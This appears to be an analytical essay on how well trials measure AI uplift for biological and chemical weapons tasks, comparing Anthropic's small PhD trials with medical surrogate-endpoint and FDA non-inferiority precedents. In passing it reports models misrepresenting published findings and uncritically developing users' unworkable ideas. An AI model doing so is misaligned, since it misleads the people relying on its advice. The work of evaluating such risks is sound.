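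Another widely quoted result has a similar problem. The paper reports that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The percentages in that part of the analysis match whole numbers of people only if about 77 people had AI, but the study had 57 participants, so the analysis must have counted some people more than once. The figure also comes from comments that people wrote after each task, so it includes anyone who didn't mention a refusal.

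### Novices compared with experts and with AI alone

Novices with AI scored higher than experts without it on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, for example, novices averaged 41% and experts 31%. Experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with 33% against 25%. However, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90. The result shows that AI and extra time together can make up for a lack of training on these questions, but not how much the AI contributed.

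The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. The best model scored 49% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, compared with the novices' 25%, and 61% on LAB-Bench, where novices with AI scored 42%. This comparison slightly overstates the models' advantage, because a novice could not have known in advance which model would score best. But it suggests that participants often had a correct answer available and did not submit it. Many tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

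Humanity's Last Exam appears to be an exception, since novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. On 18 questions, that difference is about one correct answer. Some participants had also found the questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for that set early.

Assisted novices scored 25% in the trial, but someone who copied the best model's answers would have scored twice as high, so 25% is not an upper limit on what the AI could do for novices. Uplift on a question set may therefore rise quickly as people learn to trust the models, even if the models do not improve. Once a model can answer the questions by itself, a benchmark without people would reveal most of the same capability.

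Laboratory work differs from answering questions because the model cannot do it alone, and a person who trusts a wrong answer may lose days. When participants using AI said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers often face the same choice between a quick measure and the outcome that matters. A trial may take years to show that a drug prevents strokes but only weeks to show that it lowers blood pressure. Blood pressure is then a surrogate endpoint, a quick measure that stands in for the real outcome.

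In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for trusting one:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the real outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the real outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate result, the real outcome does not depend on which treatment they had.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. It requires that the whole effect of the treatment on the real outcome passes through the surrogate:

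P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The best-known failure involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed in a preliminary phase, so the surrogate had improved in all of them. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs encainide and flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, probably by provoking other, fatal heart rhythm disturbances.

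Extra heartbeats predicted death, so they met Prentice's third condition for a surrogate. They failed the fourth because the drugs also affected survival through another mechanism.

### Does a question score qualify?

With AI access as the treatment and laboratory success as the real outcome, a question score clearly meets only the first condition, that the treatment affects it. The second, that the treatment affects laboratory success, is unresolved because the laboratory trial found no significant effect on its primary endpoint. Neither study could test the third, which concerns how scores relate to laboratory success, because different people answered the questions and did the laboratory work.

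The fourth condition probably fails. Someone who answers a troubleshooting question correctly without AI has understood the problem or found a good source, while someone with AI may have copied the answer. Two people with the same score but in different arms could therefore have very different chances of succeeding in a laboratory. AI could also help with laboratory work in ways that no question measures, for instance by getting people to start a task they would have put off.

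The comparison with CAST has limits. The heart drugs did harm, but nothing in the laboratory trial shows that AI made novices perform worse. The surrogate also made the heart drugs look too good, whereas a developer should worry more about a question score that understates uplift.

To rule out uplift, a developer could therefore assume only that if a model doesn't help novices answer questions about a procedure, it won't help them carry it out. This one-way relationship is plausible when the questions cover the work thoroughly, and it is close to Prentice's definition of a surrogate, which requires that no effect on the surrogate mean no effect on the outcome. But current models answer these questions too well for a developer to rule out uplift this way. High scores don't show how much a novice would gain in a laboratory, and to estimate that, a developer needs to know why the two studies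 disagree.

### Why the effect was smaller in the laboratory

Chance probably does not explain the whole difference between the laboratory trial and the question sets. The trial had only nine successes on its primary endpoint, so its effect is very uncertain and it could easily have missed a doubling. Its odds ratio was 0.78, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 3.0, which overlaps with the interval of 2.63 to 6.87 for the question sets. But if the true odds ratio were the same in both, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

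Differences between the models explain even less of the gap between the two studies' results. Participants in both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude models from the same period. Those in the laboratory study had versions without classifiers, which should have made the AI more useful to them.

The most popular explanation is hands-on skill, which people learn by practice and struggle to pick up from text. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The same seems to be true for trained scientists. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind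 and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) show that a lack of hands-on skill was only part of the problem. They re-examined the molecular cloning task, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a list, and a method of joining them, before starting the practical work. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

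However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Laboratory notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. So 31 of the 48 people who failed had followed a plan that could not have worked, often one the models had recommended. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 had found a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the assisted arm would have completed the task. The control arm's success rate was 18%, so the uplift ratio for cloning would have been about 1.8 instead of 0.85. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found a workable plan despite bad advice may also have been more skilful at the bench. But it shows that a mistake in the digital part of a task can look like a lack of practical skill.

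The remaining explanation is elicitation, meaning how well people get a model to use what it knows. Specialists write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, so a participant can paste a question straight into a model. Most participants in the Scale AI study asked a model directly for the answer at some point. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do, and made several serious errors that the newer models avoid. If elicitation and bad advice were the main obstacles, novices could gain much more from current models even if their manual skills had not improved.

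There is also some evidence of larger effects in practical work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that, in studies by the UK AI Security Institute, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus, which the institute tested in a laboratory. This result is close to the one for question sets, perhaps because both are written tasks. The institute also found that novices with AI could succeed at difficult laboratory work, but this does not by itself show how many would have succeeded without AI.

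### What would make question scores predictive

For the most direct test, researchers would give the same people both tasks. They would randomise novices to AI or the internet, score their answers to questions about each procedure, and then watch them attempt it. They could check whether the scores predict success within each arm, and whether people with equal scores do equally well in both arms. The second check requires a clear effect of AI in the laboratory, since otherwise there is no difference between the arms to explain. With success rates like those in the 2025 trial, that check would require many more than 153 people.

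Medical statisticians also compare effects across many trials. If drugs that lower blood pressure more also prevent more strokes, statisticians can use a new drug's effect on blood pressure to predict its effect on strokes. For AI, each data point would pair the uplift on questions about one laboratory task with the uplift on the task itself, for one generation of models. Three generations and five tasks would give 15 points. A developer could then calculate the largest uplift on questions for which the predicted laboratory uplift, including its uncertainty, stays below the margin. The two studies of February 2026 provide at most one such point, and they tested different people on different tasks.

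Better questions would also help. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI designed it because existing benchmarks use tidy figures chosen for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of real results. The tasks should more closely match the input a model gets when someone asks for help in a laboratory. But the benchmark tests AI agents rather than novices, so it cannot show whether a novice would know which image to upload or what to do with the answer.

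How much hands-on skill matters also depends on the threat scenario. *From Protocol to Pipette* notes that a novice might use AI to design an experiment and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. Most of the practical barriers would then disappear, and scores on digital tasks would be a much closer proxy for the outcome that matters. The commentary calls for trials of this whole process, with physical results as the endpoint.

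The next laboratory trial offers an easier test. Rodriguez and colleagues identified specific errors on the digital part of the cloning task that 2026 models no longer make. Before a trial with those models begins, researchers could publish a prediction of how many more people will complete the task with the better advice. If a lack of practical skill was the main obstacle in 2025, more participants will choose the right pieces of DNA, but few more will finish.

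## Small trials with PhD biologists in Anthropic's system cards

The two studies of February 2026 tested novices. Anthropic was also running trials with PhD biologists to find out whether its models were approaching a higher threshold than the one that prompted the safeguards on Claude Opus 4. It reports the results in the system cards it publishes with each major model. These trials had between 3 and 12 people per arm, and by September 2026 they no longer had control arms.

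### A protocol with 18 ways to fail

In the longest-running of these trials, biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or biodefence had to write a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric. Graders gave each protocol a score and counted how many of 18 possible critical failures it contained.

Before testing Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic preregistered two results that would each be an important sign of growing capability: an uplift ratio above 2, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the assisted arm. The measured ratio was 1.97, and the assisted arm averaged 5.8 critical failures.

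In April 2026, Anthropic reported another round of trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model offered only to selected partners. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol five times without a human participant.

| Model | People with the model | People in the control arm | Days allowed | Average score | Uplift ratio | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
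| Sonnet 3.7 | not stated | not stated | not stated | 40.3% | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Opus 4 | not stated | not stated | 2 | 49.8% | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 4 | 66.8% | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6 (shared) | 3 | not stated | not stated | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 12 | 6 (shared) | 3 | not stated | not stated | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | | | not stated | | 4.0 |

The ratio of 1.82 for Opus 4 comes from this virology task, and the 2.53 discussed earlier comes from the planning trial. Anthropic later reported the average number of failures for Opus 4.5 as 5.6 instead of 5.8 and did not explain the change.

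Opus 4.5's ratio was 1.97, just under the limit of 2. That ratio implies that the control arm averaged about 34%. If one of its 11 participants had scored about 6 points lower, the ratio would have reached 2. Anthropic published no confidence interval. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 points, the interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.5, too wide to determine whether the true ratio was above or below 2. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 did not cross the higher threshold, but acknowledged that the case was less clear than it would have liked.

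The control arm for Mythos Preview was smaller still. For arms of different sizes, the earlier formula for the detectable effect becomes:

detectable effect = 2.80 × √(1/*n*ₐ + 1/*n*꜀)

Here *n*ₐ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of people in the assisted and control arms. With 12 assisted participants and 6 controls, the smallest effect the trial can detect with 80% power is 1.4 standard deviations, or somewhat more after correcting for the small groups. With only six controls, that minimum stays above about 1.1 standard deviations no matter how many assisted participants are added.

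Anthropic reported that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control arm, so the effect was evidently large enough to detect. It did not claim a significant difference between the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 arms. A gap of 2.3 failures between groups of 12 and 10 people is statistically significant only if the standard deviation of individual failure counts is below about 2.6. Refusals might also account for part of the gap, because Anthropic said that the Mythos Preview arm used a helpful-only model but did not say which version of Opus 4.6 the other arm used.

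The model did at least as well alone as with a biologist. All five protocols it wrote alone scored at or above the middle of the range for biologists using it. Much of the uplift may therefore have come from the model's own work, as in the penetration testing trial.

### Concurrent and historical controls

In a trial with a concurrent control arm, researchers randomise people to the treatment or the control group and observe both groups over the same period. A historical control consists of results from earlier patients, taken from an old trial or from medical records. Historical controls save money and let every new patient have the treatment. But patients, ordinary care and methods of measurement change over time, and any of these changes can look like an effect of the new drug.

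The same problem is worse in AI trials because so much can change in six months. Search engines improve, people get better at using AI, and developers revise their rubrics and time limits. Most of these changes affect both a fresh control arm and the assisted arm, so they largely cancel out.

The Opus 4.5 trial shows how much reusing an older control arm can bias the uplift ratio. Its participants had four days, while those in the Opus 4 trial had two, and its control arm scored higher. Anthropic therefore compared each model with the control arm from its own trial. With the Opus 4 control arm, which averaged about 27%, the ratio for Opus 4.5 would have been about 2.4 instead of 1.97, above the limit of 2.

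Using separate control arms also changes how much the newer model seems to have improved. People with Opus 4.5 scored 34% higher than people with Opus 4, but the uplift ratio rose by only 8%. The uplift difference rose more clearly, from about 22 points to about 33. All of these comparisons depend on small control arms, and comparing two ratios combines the errors of four groups.

The counts of critical failures have no such adjustment. They averaged 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have helped people less, since it was the stronger model. Anthropic pointed out that everyone had 16 hours of working time but that the Opus 4.5 groups could spread it over four days instead of three. The groups also consisted of different people, and chance alone could shift the average of ten people by about one failure.

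If those factors can produce a gap of 1.0 in the wrong direction, they could also produce much of the 1.3 gap between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. The comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is better because both groups had three days. But Anthropic did not state whether the two groups and their shared control arm worked at the same time, or whether it assigned participants at random. If it added the Mythos Preview group later, the six controls were partly historical too.

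### From a ratio to an absolute line

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic would consider the result notable if the assisted arm averaged fewer than 1.8 of the 18 critical failures (10%). This was the only criterion, so the control arm no longer affected the decision.

An uplift ratio measures how much the AI adds, while an absolute line measures what people can produce with it, regardless of how much the AI contributed, so the two can lead to different conclusions. If AI raises scores from 5% to 15%, the ratio is 3, but every protocol may still be useless. Conversely, unusually skilled virologists might come close to the line without AI, and a developer would then attribute to the model an ability the virologists already had.

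An absolute threshold avoids the noise from a tiny control arm, and the maximum possible score can't put it out of reach. But whether a trial crosses it depends heavily on who takes part, how long they have and how strictly graders apply the rubric.

The new threshold was also much harder to meet than the old one. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had preregistered an average of 4.5 failures as an important signal. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, low enough to meet that earlier threshold.

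Anthropic had warned in November that it might revise the criteria, calling them highly conservative because even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. In April, it justified the stricter threshold by saying that the task concerned a known, published method. That argument is reasonable, but it applied equally to the task in November. Anthropic also did not describe the new threshold as preregistered, so readers can't tell whether it chose 1.8 before seeing the results.

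The change had little practical effect because Anthropic now treated this trial as evidence about CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, and was already applying the corresponding safeguards to Mythos Preview. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could cause far more harm than past catastrophes.

Although the trial was small, it shows that the average number of critical failures with Mythos Preview was above 1.8. Anthropic reports that the best protocol had two critical failures and that all but two participants had at least four. Given these figures and the average of 4.3, the standard deviation is at most about 2.5 failures, so the 95% interval for the average is no wider than about 2.7 to 5.9. This interval excludes the new threshold of 1.8 but includes the old one of 4.5.

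### The average and the best participant

An average can be a poor warning sign when one success is enough to cause a disaster. If one of the 12 people with Mythos Preview had written a flawless protocol instead of one with four failures, the group's average would have fallen only from 4.3 failures to 4.0, still far from the threshold.

A simple calculation shows how late the line could give a warning. If each of the 18 failures occurred independently with probability *p*, then:

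average number of failures = 18 × *p*

share of protocols with no failures = (1 − *p*)¹⁸

At the line of 1.8 critical failures, *p* is 0.1 and about 15% of protocols have no critical failure. At the old line of 4.5, about 0.6% have none. These figures assume that failures are independent, which real failures are not. The share of flawless protocols would be higher if a few people were much more able than the rest, and lower if everyone failed the same step. But an average of 1.8 could easily mean that at least several percent of people can already write a protocol that passes.

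Anthropic used the opposite approach in a second trial of Mythos Preview. Ten PhD biologists without weapons expertise each had up to 16 hours with the model to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Several outside experts graded the plans independently. The result would have been notable if graders had found even one plan both credible and substantially improved by the model, and if the results had stood out from those of earlier models.

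No plan met the standard. Even the best had technical gaps, and graders noticed that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. The graders considered the results similar to those with earlier models.

Judging by the best participant suits the threat better, but the result then depends strongly on how many people are tested. If 5% of biologists could write a dangerous plan with the model's help, a trial of ten would include at least one of them only about 40% of the time, while a trial of 50 would do so 92% of the time. A result of no successes among ten is still consistent with a success rate as high as about 26%.

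Comparing groups by their best result also favors the larger group. If AI made no difference, the best protocol from 12 assisted people and 6 controls would still come from the assisted group two-thirds of the time. The top score is also the one most likely to have benefited from a generous grader, so a developer should have other experts regrade it before acting on it.

Another weakness of the scenario trial was that it had no control arm. Graders had to judge from the plan itself how much the model had contributed, without seeing what the same person would have written without it. The requirement that results stand out from earlier models was also a historical comparison. If each model helped slightly more than the last, none might ever stand out, even if the total improvement became large.

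A third rule falls between judging by the average and judging by the best result. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to work with Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. If a third of them, and at least three people, had given a 4, Anthropic would have taken that as a sign of CB-2 capability. A minority too small to raise the median to 4 can meet this rule, but a single enthusiastic rater can't. The median rating was 2, meaning specific help that saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave a 4.

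### Experts or novices

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that experts gain dangerous abilities from AI before novices do. Experts can ask precise questions, recognise wrong answers and carry out the practical work, so a model may make them dangerous long before it makes novices dangerous. If so, a developer that tests only novices will get its warning too late.

The opposing argument is that novices are far more numerous, so a small change in what they can do may matter more than a large change for experts. The quantity of interest is:

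additional successes = number of people who try × rise in their success rate

Suppose, as an illustration, that 10,000 experts and a million novices attempted an attack. Raising the experts' success rate from 1% to 2% would add 100 successes, the same number as raising the novices' rate from zero to 0.01%. The argument is hard to settle because nobody knows how many experts or novices would attempt an attack.

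The example also shows why novice trials can miss the danger they are meant to detect. Researchers would need about 30,000 novices to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at a rate of 0.01%. Detecting the experts' change from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 people per arm, which is more feasible but still about 200 times the size of Anthropic's groups.

A trial with PhD biologists can also provide evidence about novices, mainly when the biologists fail. If trained biologists can't write a workable protocol with the model's help, people with less training probably can't either. Success by the biologists would not show that novices could do the same. This inference works when the threshold is an absolute score but not when it is a ratio of scores with and without AI, because experts score higher without AI and so have less room to improve. A ratio of 1.97 among PhDs is compatible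 with a much larger one among undergraduates.

Anthropic's tests with specialists gave conflicting evidence about who benefits most from its models. According to Anthropic, several specialists who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helped most where the user knew least, but one of them warned that people might get this impression because they miss errors outside their own field. In tests of the next model, Anthropic found that chemists with more expertise benefited more.

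Both observations could be true, because a beginner can learn a lot from a model and still miss a mistake that ruins the plan. Anthropic found with a later model that people who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their own work. Participants' own opinions are therefore a poor measure of novice uplift, and someone independent needs to check their work.

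The case for testing experts is stronger when a trial is meant to give an early warning. But Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, and only a trial of such people can measure how much they gain.

### Teams, specialists and three chemists without AI

In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of the safeguards, for vetted partners. Anthropic did not report a new round of the virology protocol trial, but it repeated the catastrophic scenario trial with five teams of three. Each team had a PhD biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. RAND had suggested a similar mix in its 2024 trial, but that trial also had four control teams.

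The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages. All five chose the same general class of agent, and experts found critical gaps in every plan. The trial had no control teams, so it can't show whether the model led the teams to the same choice or whether they would have made it anyway.

A chemical weapons trial did have a control arm, with seven PhD chemists using the model and three using only the internet. Anthropic reported "significant uplift" but gave no scores, so it is unclear whether the term meant statistical significance. By the formula for unequal arms, a trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of about two standard deviations or more. If the outcome were success or failure, five successes out of seven with the model and none out of three without it would not be statistically significant, even in a one-sided test.

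Anthropic was most worried by the result of a trial on a beneficial task. Six PhD biologists, each paired with a language model expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Anthropic took this as a sign that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and called it the strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2 capability.

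Six teams can't establish that. If the two groups were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, so the ranking does fit Anthropic's interpretation. It would also be quite likely if specialists still had a modest advantage. Moreover, every team had the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage on this task would have been without it. Testing the claim would require four groups:

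| | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | tested | not tested |
| Generalists | tested | not tested |

The gap between specialists and generalists without AI, minus the gap with AI, would show how much of the specialists' advantage the model removed. There was no control arm without AI, so expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without it. These estimates are useful, but they are still guesses.

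Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, mainly because the model was weak at generating original ideas and at strategic judgement. The company called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. As a precaution, it launched Fable 5 with the broad biology restrictions described earlier.

### Skipping the human trials for Opus 5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it ran no expert red-teaming or uplift trials for biological or chemical risks. Anthropic said it used only automated tests because the model was no more capable than Mythos 5.

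Those tests alone did not support the explanation, because Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on them and slightly better on some. Anthropic ranked it lower mainly because of a small experiment in which models had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein design project and produce 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Of two runs with an early version of Opus 5, one produced 17 unranked designs and the other produced none because the model got stuck checking its own work.

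Three runs are weak evidence for leaving out the human trials, especially because a person working with the model could have told it to stop checking and continue. The decision mattered because Opus 5 received the same safeguards as the older Opus 4.8, not the wider biology restrictions on Fable 5. Repeating every trial for every release would be impractical, and a developer can reasonably rely on results from a stronger model if it has good evidence that the other model is stronger at helping people.

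### Mythos 5.1 and the outside review

Anthropic brought back human testing for Claude Mythos 5.1, but without a control arm. Biology experts gave the model a median rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift, and those who had tested both models rated it no higher than Mythos 5. Only three chemists gave ratings. Anthropic reported that two considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3, and one gave it a 0. The median of those ratings is 3 and the mean is 2, so the result changes by a whole level depending on which is used.

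For the first time, some of Anthropic's science fellows also took part as non-experts. They tried to design a dangerous agent from instructions similar to the experts'. The model contributed substantially to their designs, but graders considered the plans only marginally feasible.

Anthropic also repeated the crop disease exercise with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher on average. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concluded that generalists with the model largely close the gap but that specialists keep a modest advantage. With five or six teams, chance alone could produce a change this large from the June result. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model, but none of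 them attempted it without the model.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It cited the weaknesses it had found in Mythos 5 and added that Mythos 5.1 gave unreliable technical estimates and sometimes misrepresented published findings. Some of these faults may have been worse in the helpful-only version that experts tested, which slightly reduced Anthropic's confidence in the decision. The company kept the wider biology safeguards anyway.

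Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the threshold, but they objected to how much the decision depended on the subjective judgements of perhaps fewer than ten experts. They also suspected that one automated biology test understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. They criticised Anthropic for not disclosing any independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside organisations access to assess other risks.

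The reviewers recommended more experts, new automated tests and an outside assessor with access to the unpublished data. More experts would reduce the influence of any one rater, which matters when three chemists' ratings range from 0 to 3. But with no control arm, even a hundred experts would still be estimating what people could do without the model. An outside assessor could help more immediately, for example by checking the individual scores, how closely graders agreed and when Anthropic set its criteria.

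Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, judging it only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 and also below the CB-2 threshold. Unlike Opus 5, it received the wider biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company also kept strong biology safeguards on the general version of its next model, but let biomedical research organisations apply for access to the less restricted version.

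## A drug-safety precedent: the FDA's 2008 rule for diabetes medicines

Anthropic set numerical limits for uplift, but it compared them with estimates from small groups and published no confidence intervals. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with diabetes medicines. It wanted to know whether new drugs caused heart attacks and strokes, but companies' trials were too small to show whether they did. The FDA tied approval to the upper end of the confidence interval, so companies had to show that any added risk was limited.

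### Why the FDA set a limit

Companies had won approval for diabetes drugs by showing that they lowered blood sugar, a surrogate endpoint. Trial data then raised concerns that some diabetes drugs caused cardiovascular harm. According to an FDA (2018) background document for its advisers, an analysis of 42 trials of rosiglitazone suggested that the drug increased heart attacks by 43% and cardiovascular deaths by 64%. In trials of muraglitazar, 1.5% of patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.7% of the other patients.

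Companies' approval trials could rarely confirm or dispel such a suspicion, because they were short and mostly enrolled low-risk patients. When the FDA reviewed three new drugs in 2008, it counted only 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events in their entire trial programmes. If 40 events split evenly between two arms of equal size, the 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.54 to 1.86, so a trial could show no difference between the arms even if the drug raised the risk by 80%.

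### Two limits, 1.8 and 1.3

The FDA set out the new rule in *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance document for drug companies. The rule uses the ratio of the cardiovascular event rate on the new drug to the rate in the control group. The next step depends on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that ratio.

| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | The company needs more data, if necessary from a large safety trial, before it applies for approval |
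| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA can approve the drug, but generally requires a further trial to bring the upper end below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The company generally needs no further cardiovascular trial |

The FDA also warned that an estimated risk ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring, even if the upper end of its confidence interval was below 1.8. The lower end would then be at least about 1.25, so the trial would have shown that the drug was harmful.

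The number of events needed to pass follows from the formula for the standard error of a ratio's logarithm. If *d* events split about evenly between two equal arms, the standard error is:

√(1/(*d*/2) + 1/(*d*/2)) = 2/√*d*

The upper end of the interval lies 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. For a harmless drug to pass 90% of the time, the logarithm of the limit *M* must be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors above zero, which gives:

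*d* = 4 × 3.24² / (ln *M*)²

For a limit of 1.8, ln *M* is 0.588 and *d* is about 122. For 1.3, ln *M* is 0.262 and *d* is about 611. Slides by the software company SAS give the same two figures. The table adds a limit of 1.5, which later came up as an alternative.

| Limit | Events needed | Highest estimate that passes | Chance that a drug with 30% more risk passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.26 | 44% |
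| 1.5 | 256 | 1.17 | 21% |
| 1.3 | 611 | 1.11 | 2.5% |

The last column shows why the FDA wanted two stages. The looser standard kept trials before approval to a manageable size, but a drug that raised the risk by 30% would often meet it, so the later trial was meant to catch such a drug.

### What the trials found and what they cost

Companies then ran much larger trials in patients at higher risk. For three drugs, the trials before approval had recorded 40, 38 and 18 events, and the new trials recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621. The saxagliptin trial alone randomised 16,492 people.

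By October 2018, companies had completed eight such trials, and none found that the drug increased the combined risk of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke. Some found that it reduced the risk. One of these tested semaglutide, now sold as Ozempic, in 3,297 people before approval. The company had planned for at least 122 events, enough to test the 1.8 limit, but the reduction in risk was large enough to be statistically significant. RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes* reports that results like these led the FDA to approve some of the drugs for reducing cardiovascular deaths.

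The trials also revealed harms they were not designed to detect. More patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized with heart failure, and canagliflozin was associated with more amputations. The FDA added heart failure to saxagliptin's label, according to AJMC's *After FDA Panel Vote Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials*.

Hirshberg and Katz, in *Cardiovascular Outcome Studies With Novel Antidiabetes Agents*, estimated that these trials cost $20,000 to $40,000 per patient and about $250 million each. They worried that small companies could no longer develop diabetes drugs by themselves and that the expense might draw money away from studying other risks. Both worked for AstraZeneca, which had to pay for such trials, so they had an interest in the argument. They also noted that the European regulator required these trials only when a company made specific claims or something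 suggested harm, whereas the FDA required every new diabetes drug to be cleared by a trial.

### Why the FDA relaxed the rule

In October 2018, the FDA asked its advisers whether every new diabetes drug should still have to rule out an unacceptable cardiovascular risk, even without a warning sign. They voted ten to nine in favour. The FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) record that most wanted to replace the two-stage system, and that many supported a single limit before approval, such as 1.5.

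In 2020, the FDA replaced the 2008 guidance with a draft, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, that dropped the numerical limits. The FDA explained that no trial had found an increased risk of the events the rule was meant to prevent. The draft recommended that late-stage trials provide at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to a new drug and include at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease. These are minimum amounts of data and don't set how certain a company must be about the drug's risk. The FDA could still ask for enough events to rule out a particular risk if there was a specific concern.

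AI developers could not relax a similar rule on the same grounds. They intend each model to be more capable than the last, so a run of reassuring uplift trials is weaker evidence about the next model than a run of reassuring diabetes trials is about the next drug. Even with diabetes drugs, most of the FDA's advisers wanted to judge each one individually, including drugs in the same class.

### Reversing the burden of proof

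The FDA's rule is a form of non-inferiority testing. An ordinary trial begins from the null hypothesis that the treatment makes no difference, and researchers keep that assumption unless the data contradict it. A non-inferiority trial begins from the opposite assumption, that the treatment is worse than the comparison by at least a set margin. For the first stage of the diabetes rule, with *R* as the true risk ratio, the two hypotheses were:

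- null hypothesis: *R* ≥ 1.8
- alternative: *R* < 1.8

Rejecting this null hypothesis means the upper end of the interval is below 1.8. If a company runs a tiny trial, the interval is wide, the null hypothesis is not rejected and the drug does not pass. A company therefore gains nothing by running an uninformative trial, whereas under the ordinary test the smallest trials are the most likely to show "no significant difference".

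In an uplift trial, the null hypothesis would be that the uplift ratio is at or above the developer's margin. OpenAI's 2024 trial and Meta's hacking trial both found no significant uplift, and the companies described the effect as "at most mild" or "negligible". Because the trials had no margin, they could not have passed a non-inferiority test.

### Where a margin comes from

Most medical non-inferiority trials test whether a new drug works, in situations where giving patients a placebo would be unethical because an effective treatment exists. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes how to derive a margin for these trials:

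1. Estimate the benefit of the existing drug from earlier placebo-controlled trials, usually taking the cautious end of the interval. A new drug that is worse than the old one by this whole amount might do nothing at all, so the margin can never be larger.
2. Decide how much of that benefit patients can afford to lose. This is a clinical judgement, and it usually gives a smaller margin.

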